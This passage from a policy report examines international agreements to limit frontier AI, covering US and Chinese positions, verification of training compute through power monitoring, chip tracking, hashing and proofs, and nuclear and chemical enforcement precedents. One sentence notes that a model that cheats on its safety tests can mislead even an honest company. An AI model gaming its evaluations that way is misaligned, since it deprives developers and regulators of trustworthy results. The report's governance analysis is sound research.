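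The case for the agreement depends heavily on how likely extinction is, and expert estimates of that risk are opinions about something that has never happened. People who put the risk at 0.1% or expect developers to solve the problem along the way will think the agreement sacrifices far too much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They also admit that governments currently lack the political will for it. They offer a version that builds up in stages, but the draft treaty's commentary does not recommend smaller steps, because its drafters think there may not be time.

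### The Trump administration's case against binding rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed the dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, Stan reports. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

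The administration's case is partly about sovereignty. Americans built much of the technology, and the administration does not want an international body to control it. The case is also about security. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people already use in cyberattacks, is for American companies to keep their lead. On this view, a rule that slows American companies makes the country less safe, especially if China agrees to it and then breaks it.

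The security argument is partly valid against a one-sided pause. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the same estimate suggests that the lead offers fairly little protection. A lead also does not prevent accidents in the leading country's laboratories, which are what MIRI fears most.

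A limit that binds both countries avoids the problem of pausing alone, but the United States and China would want different terms. If the agreement preserved the American lead, China would have little reason to accept it, just as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. If it removed the lead, as MIRI's treaty would, the United States would give up more than China. A new American administration might be friendlier to international institutions, but its interests would still conflict with China's.

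The Trump administration supports some agreements. It has accepted the incident channel and the military pledge, and it offered to lead an international effort to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The first two are narrow agreements with a single rival and create no new institution, and the biological offer concerns other people's weapons, not American AI companies. Proposals with these features probably have the best chance of US support while Trump is president.

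China is more open to global institutions, at least in public. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal commits China to little while the United States refuses to take part, so it is little evidence of whether China would admit inspectors to its own data centres.

### Poorer countries and access to AI

Most countries have no frontier AI company, and many have very few advanced chips. Their governments worry both that AI built elsewhere will harm them and that safety rules will keep them from developing their own. At the Bridgetown summit, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported efforts to keep frontier AI under human control. According to Xinhua, they also proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for shared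 regional pools of AI chips, to give each country a basic level of computing power. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for more investment in AI in developing countries.

Other leaders have raised the same concern. Guterres told the Security Council that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures. Balakrishnan said that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake. The Norwegian and Finnish statement asks governments to reduce the risks without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

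An AI agreement could be modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accept inspections in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But that exchange was followed by resentment of export controls, and an AI agreement that offered poorer countries only inspections and chip restrictions would probably cause the same resentment sooner.

MIRI's proposed treaty is more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect: its limits on new training would apply to the United States and China as well as to Barbados. But companies that had already trained larger models could keep using them, and countries outside the treaty would lose the right to run large groups of AI chips. The threat of losing that right, more than any benefit of membership, would give poorer countries a strong reason to join.

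Shared chip pools could make the bargain more attractive. A few regional centres would give many countries computing power they could not afford alone, and inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than if each country built its own. Governments could agree to monitoring in return for access, as buyers of nuclear equipment accept safeguards. The countries and companies that supply the chips would have to pay for much of this, and the Bridgetown participants left open how much each would contribute.

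## How could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

Inspectors could count AI chips and data centres and measure how much electricity they use. Most proposed limits on AI, however, apply to training compute, which inspectors would have to work out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, but averages only 40% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the company uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). That is 35 times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers. The chips alone would draw about 100 megawatts (MW), so the site would be easy to notice.

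A developer willing to wait needs far fewer chips. About 800 could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year while drawing less than 1 MW. An agreement's compute threshold therefore determines how small a site inspectors must be able to detect.

### Finding a data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, and the strictest limit, in MIRI's treaty, is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The table applies the calculation above to each limit and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

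| Ban on training above | H100 chips needed to reach it in a year | Power, without cooling | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two proposals) | 80,000 | 80 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one proposal) | 800 | 0.8 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 80 | 0.08 MW | Very unlikely |

A large data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s. This estimate comes from a single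 analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied a site with 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require registration. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Many businesses use that much, but most close at night, so their average demand is only about half their peak. Chips training a model run around the clock, so their average demand stays close to their peak. Of 796 larger buildings with detailed records, only six had an average demand above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A 16-chip site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

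Utilities already look for suspicious electricity use. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave the lists to the police. In Canada, BC Hydro compared readings from power lines and customer meters to find illegal cannabis farms, and reduced electricity theft by over 80%. But these utilities were working with their own governments. Under a treaty, the government itself may be suspected of cheating, and foreign inspectors would depend on it for the records. Inspectors would also have to visit sites they were unsure about. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States alone would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency makes. The IAEA carries out about a tenth as many field verifications worldwide.

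### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on the chips. If inspectors knew where all the chips were, they would not need to search for data centres. Few companies make the chips, and searching for giant buildings will become less reliable as developers get better at training one model across several data centres.

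The simplest method is for inspectors to visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 km away. This check fails if somebody extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location checks for a more immediate purpose, enforcing American export controls that large-scale smuggling has undermined.

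Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the number in the 100,000-chip training run, so an agreement would need a thorough count of existing chips at the start.

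### Six layers of evidence

Checking compliance requires knowing what chips are doing as well as where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this problem in two, much as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and proposes six layers of verification.

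| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Work that differs from the declaration | Simple forms are common, but treaties need much stronger ones | Trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer |
| **Network taps** | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Mostly designs | A trusted computing cluster for analysis |
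| **Power meters and other sensors** | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Simulations and small tests | A trusted cluster to repeat declared work |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Anything that employees know about | Nearly ready | Employees who are willing to report |
| **Interviews with staff** | Inconsistent accounts | Nearly ready | Access to staff, and other evidence to ask them about |
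| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already in use | Inspectors who can confirm a tip |

Chips with the right security features could keep a protected log of their own activity. These logs would give inspectors the most detailed evidence, but one side would have to trust hardware that the other side may have designed. Older chips without these features might need replacing. One proposal that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 tiny circuits across each chip to deduct every operation from a licensed allowance. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody had built a working prototype when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026.

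A network tap copies the data passing between chips. Because it is a separate device, inspectors could add it to existing data centres. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, while a finished model that answers questions sends out mainly text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what chips can do. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which is enough to send answers but too slow for efficient joint training with other groups of chips. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see any code.

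Sensors can also detect training from a data centre's power use. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that recognises this rhythm in ordinary power-meter readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a data centre that was not training AI would still set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also trigger the program. The biggest limitation is that Kimpson and colleagues tested it only on simulated data.

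*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test of whether a chip's electric current can be used to check that it is doing its declared work. A sensor measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI. The test covered only one chip, not a whole data centre.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. A government or company would find it hard to train a frontier model without many employees knowing, so an agreement could give employees a confidential way to report violations and a reward for doing so. Defectors revealed far more about Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, than inspectors did, but Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until about 16 years after it began. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their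 accounts. Better lie detection might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they are often unwilling to show it to other countries.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent and think that a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself. A state would then have to defeat all six to hide a violation. But the versions available in the next few years will be incomplete and will depend on one another. For example, a power meter might show that a data centre is doing unexplained work, but inspectors would need interviews or access to the computers to find out what it is.

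Verification could also leak secrets, slow research and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. Some proposed chip features would let a verifier switch chips off as well as monitor them. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve each use of any such feature.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Weights and training code are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and no government would let a rival's inspectors read those of its leading developers. Most plans for avoiding this use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore hand over a hash today and prove later that it has not altered the file. Inspectors could use hashes in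 four steps:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables calculate a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and send only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate computing cluster that both sides have examined.
4. This cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and tells the inspectors only whether it matched the declaration and followed the rules.

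*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the first step. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. The researchers have published only a specification, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

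Random sampling keeps the work manageable, as it does for nuclear inspectors. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Even one false record in a thousand may be too many. If every record represented the same amount of computing, 0.1% of the 100,000-chip run would be about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit for training a new model but more than three times its limit for further training of an existing one. Inspectors would need more checks to enforce the second limit at a site of this size.

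Repeating a computation is also difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently and may not give identical results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company divides the work into blocks and records hashes and values at the boundaries. A checker then reruns selected blocks inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and accepts small numerical differences. Several enclaves can check different blocks at the same time.

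The shared cluster in the third step may be the hardest part to provide. Each government would have to trust the cluster not to leak that government's secrets or give false answers. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### A working prototype

Cryptography can replace the shared cluster for some purposes. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions announced FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which model produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to any reply, and a user can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

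Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof was about 19 megabytes and took around 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

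Proving every reply of a popular model would take too much computing to be practical. But if inspectors demanded proofs for one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, the extra computing would be only about 7%. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. However, FlashProve shows only that a particular model wrote a reply. It doesn't show what the data centre's other chips were doing or how the company trained the model.

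### Rules on development and rules on use

Limits on training are easier to check than limits on use because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, while running the finished model takes far less equipment. In the baseline test for FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick ran on eight H100 chips. Eight such chips fit in a single server that draws about 10 kilowatts, and MIRI's draft treaty would not require anyone to register a cluster that small.

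Rules on how AI is used are also harder to check by measurement. An agreement might prohibit helping people to plan cyberattacks, but a model uses the same chips and about the same power to write an attack as a defence. Inspectors would have to examine the content, which often belongs to private customers or government agencies. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding a model's weights so closely that they cannot leave the data centre, then monitoring everything the model does there. This could work for a company's most capable models, but not for weights that anyone can download.

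Compliance is hardest to check for weapons and other mobile devices. Inspectors can't examine a drone in flight, and armies do not want rivals to know how their drones choose targets.

Some rules cover both development and use. Governments might require tests of whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and allow its release only if the results are acceptable. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company tested the same model it released, and a tool like FlashProve could help. They would also need a reliable test, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as in its early stages. A model that cheats on its tests can mislead even an honest company.

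An agreement to pause training could use a simpler check. Any training would be a violation, so inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes growing interest in this approach but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. Governments may find that easier to accept than a complete halt, especially if they want new models for medicine or defence.

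### How soon could it work?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most optimistic of the large studies. It concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It reaches this conclusion despite assuming that developers can spread training across many small data centres at little cost, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute they need. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. The report's plan needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a shared data centre that both sides have checked.

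Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious work. They rated projects in which countries pool resources as verifiable now, along with agreements to share chips or knowledge, as long as the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse. The rating for rules on data centres goes from "no" today to "yes" after five years, and the rating for a system to detect AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe". For AI-enabled weapons, verification improves only from "very limited" to "limited".

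Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology and say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They think governments could make up for much of this gap by giving inspectors more access, since an inspector who can walk through a data centre and count chips relies less on sensors. This would require more political will, because governments would have to accept more intrusion from a rival when the tools for protecting their secrets were least developed.

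Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and found that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are ready now, at least where operators cooperate. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The EU's rules already use a compute threshold, but the EU still relies on figures reported by developers. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does, because nobody can make a chip completely tamper-proof.

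The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Ansari's longest estimates are for new chips, while the Oxford plan adds separate devices to existing data centres. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years. But "five years of serious effort" assumes political commitment that is missing today. The agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and another of its authors worked on the six-layer study.

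Governments can make an agreement before every verification tool is ready. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. With better tools, the data centres could restart for permitted work. Shutting down the industry would be very expensive, so a government that might want such an agreement has a good reason to pay for the tools in advance.

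The next step is to test the tools in ordinary data centres, where thousands of chips do many jobs at once. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, calls for voluntary trials in Australia, which has 160 data centres but no frontier AI company to protect. It concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. Joint research might help, because both sides would know how the equipment works. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the US and China could develop verification methods that both would trust.

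Tests of verification equipment should include teams that try to defeat it. Most of the hardware methods have not been tested against a determined government, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until there is substantial progress. Even perfect measurements would show only that a developer had followed the technical rule, not that its models were safe.

### Judging a whole country

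About once a year, the IAEA reviews whether each country is keeping its nuclear promises. It compares three kinds of information: what the government reports, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns from other sources, such as news reports and other governments. No single measurement is enough to settle the question. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses in these reviews and looks for an AI equivalent of each.

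Suppose a country declares 50,000 AI chips. Inspectors count 50,000 at the declared sites, but sellers' records show 60,000 deliveries, and a local newspaper reports an undeclared new data centre. These discrepancies give the inspectors specific questions to ask, though they don't prove a violation, since the missing chips may be in a warehouse or the newspaper may be wrong. A false answer would have to fit the inspectors' count, the sellers' records and the newspaper report.

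Krawec examines three of the tools in detail. The easiest to copy is a database that automatically collects public information about nuclear activities twice a day and labels it by country and facility for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission, using company announcements, scientific papers and shipping data. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as high and that of a voluntary reporting scheme as medium. AI companies already publish some safety information about new models and could add summaries of their compute use, but they would choose what to leave out.

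Krawec gives a low rating to a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, the AI version of the nuclear inventory. No international body has the power to demand such a list. But it would make the other tools much more useful, because analysts who found an unfamiliar data centre in a news report could check whether its owner had declared it.

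## What happens when a country breaks an agreement or leaves it?

Inspectors who find an undeclared nuclear plant can report it, but they cannot close it or punish its owner. Other governments then decide whether it amounts to a breach and what to do about it.

### From an inspector's report to a penalty

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's board of 35 member states. If the board agrees, it tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's own penalties, such as ending its assistance, are mild for a government that wants a bomb. Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

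Chemical weapons violations are handled similarly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the conference of all members can suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer the most serious cases to the Security Council.

Politics affects cases well before they reach the Security Council. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) point out that the IAEA's statute does not define non-compliance, so the director general and the board have some freedom to decide how serious a violation must be to count. In 2004, for example, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find non-compliance. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six formal cases of non-compliance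 in the agency's history.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and declared its nuclear material in May 1992. Inspectors soon noticed that the declared plutonium did not match the nuclear waste, which suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that seemed to hold waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty.

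The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

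The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed in October 1994, achieved more. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but they never learned how much plutonium the country already had.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it left the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had served all but one day of that notice in 1993. It cited threats from the United States. *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2003) quotes a ruling-party commentary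 about avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq".

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council responded with the first of many rounds of sanctions. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the country now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. The sanctions have also weakened, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored them.

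The inspectors did their job in this case by noticing the discrepancy within months. Other governments then had more than ten years to act before the first test, but only the freeze clearly slowed the programme. Critics reply that the freeze rewarded North Korea for stopping one route to a bomb while the country secretly began another.

### Iran

The Security Council was much tougher on Iran at first. In 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the following year it reported the case to the Council. When Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, the Council passed a series of sanctions, which Russia and China did not veto. The United States and the EU added harsher ones on oil and banking. Wasil credits sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. But Iran kept enriching in the meantime, and went from fewer than 200 working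 centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 installed ones by late 2013.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment, and other countries lifted many of their sanctions. The negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months, so that other governments would have time to react. They also made sure that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Diplomats called this "snapback".

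The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. The Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspections were too weak. It restored American sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, and UN sanctions returned a month later. The procedure worked as designed, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called it invalid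 and have not felt bound by the result.

Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, but a second war began on 28 February 2026. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that a US–Iranian interim deal in June was expected to bring inspectors back to the enrichment plants. They did not return, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both have a veto.

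In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

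Iran says that the attacks caused its non-compliance and that monitoring talks cannot proceed under military threat. Western governments reply by citing the IAEA's director general, who says that no technical obstacle prevents access. Iran's safety argument is partly reasonable while the strikes continue, but it does not explain why Iran has not even reported what happened to its uranium. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left the rest of the world without most of its knowledge of the programme.

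### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped arrange an alternative. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and had shipped them abroad by mid-2014. Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal in less than a year because of the threat of force and pressure from Russia, its ally.

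The Syrian government then attacked opposition areas with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and in April 2017 it used sarin again. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year. But no state has a veto in the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Until then, its own investigators could say only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2020 its new team attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force.

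In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization, the first such suspension of any state. Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. The suspension had little visible effect on President Assad's government, which continued to deny the chemical attacks and did not resolve the gaps in its declaration. The prospects for inspections improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government promised to help inspectors find any remaining weapons.

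### Russia and New START

Russia lost its seat on the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in November 2023, after failing to win enough votes for re-election. It remained a full member and kept its vote in the conference. The following year the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies. The United States imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that the OPCW did not open an official investigation into the allegations.

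New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down gradually. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the United States of violations. The treaty let either side withdraw on three months' notice but did not provide for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. It responded proportionately, by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, but this left both countries knowing less about each other's nuclear forces.

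Russia said it would stay within the warhead limits of New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the years ahead.

### Which penalties changed behaviour?

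| Tool | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicity** | OPCW names the Syrian air force, 2020 | Denial, but firmer grounds for further penalties |
| **Loss of rights** | Syria's vote, 2021; Russia's council seat, 2023 | Little visible effect |
| **Supply cut-off** | Fuel oil for North Korea, 2002 | North Korea ended the freeze and expelled inspectors |
| **Sanctions** | Iran, 2006–2015 | A deal, after years of further enrichment |
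| **Sanctions** | North Korea, since 2006 | A growing arsenal |
| **Threat of force** | Syria, 2013 | Removal of the declared stockpile, then new attacks |
| **Force** | Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Damaged plants and very little inspection |

Pressure seems to have worked best when it came with an offer the government could accept. Iran got relief from sanctions, and Syria avoided an American attack. But these bargains lasted only while both sides kept their promises. Cutting off North Korea's oil was an understandable response to cheating, but it removed the country's main reason for keeping its nuclear freeze.

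These cases make penalties look weaker than they are, because all of them involve governments that defied an agreement. Governments that obeyed for fear of penalties left no crisis to study. The cases are still the relevant ones for judging how penalties affect a state that strongly wants what an agreement forbids.

### Leaving an AI agreement

A government can also leave an agreement lawfully. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how this should work if the NATO countries and China agreed to cap the compute used to train AI models. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it would end. Most set out how a member can leave.

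Finke proposes that the agreement last five years. During this time, a new organisation would work out how safe AI development must become before the members raise the limit. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready. The rule is reasonable for a threat from outside, but it offers less protection against another member. A member that already has large data centres could begin training on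 the day its notice ends. The others would need to give notice almost immediately to avoid falling behind, so one departure could end the whole agreement.

Exit rules also affect who joins. A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is, or whether its rivals will comply, risks less by joining if it can leave quickly. But it gets less from its rivals' promises, because they can leave quickly too. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. That treaty limited warships and held its members for about 14 years. The precedent is only modestly encouraging, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

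What a country keeps when it leaves an agreement may matter more than how long it must wait before leaving. North Korea left the NPT with a reactor, a reprocessing plant and fuel containing plutonium. A country leaving an AI agreement would keep its chips, its model weights and its trained engineers. If it also kept everything it had gained as a member, such as chips from a shared pool, an ambitious government might do best to join, collect the benefits and leave when it was ready. The IAEA's statute partly addresses this problem by keeping a state that leaves the agency bound by its contracts for projects the agency has assisted. An AI agreement could similarly require that chips supplied under it stay open to inspection after a member leaves. That would deter some governments from joining, mainly those that already expected to leave.

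Ending the limits safely is harder than writing an exit clause. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke notes that companies could spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its judgement. Finke also considers ending the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but objects that someone who wanted them to continue could deliberately cause an incident. Leaving the decision to a later organisation postpones the problem and gives a member that wants to resume training a reason to reject every set of conditions until the five years run out.

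### Catching a violation in time

A penalty deters a country from cheating only if the country cannot get the benefit before it is penalized. Suppose a country secretly trains a forbidden model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Suppose also that the finished model is worth 100 points to its government, the penalty subtracts 30 points, and inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting the training.

If the inspectors detect the run early enough for other countries to stop it, the government has a 20% chance of gaining 100 points and an 80% chance of losing 30:

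0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4

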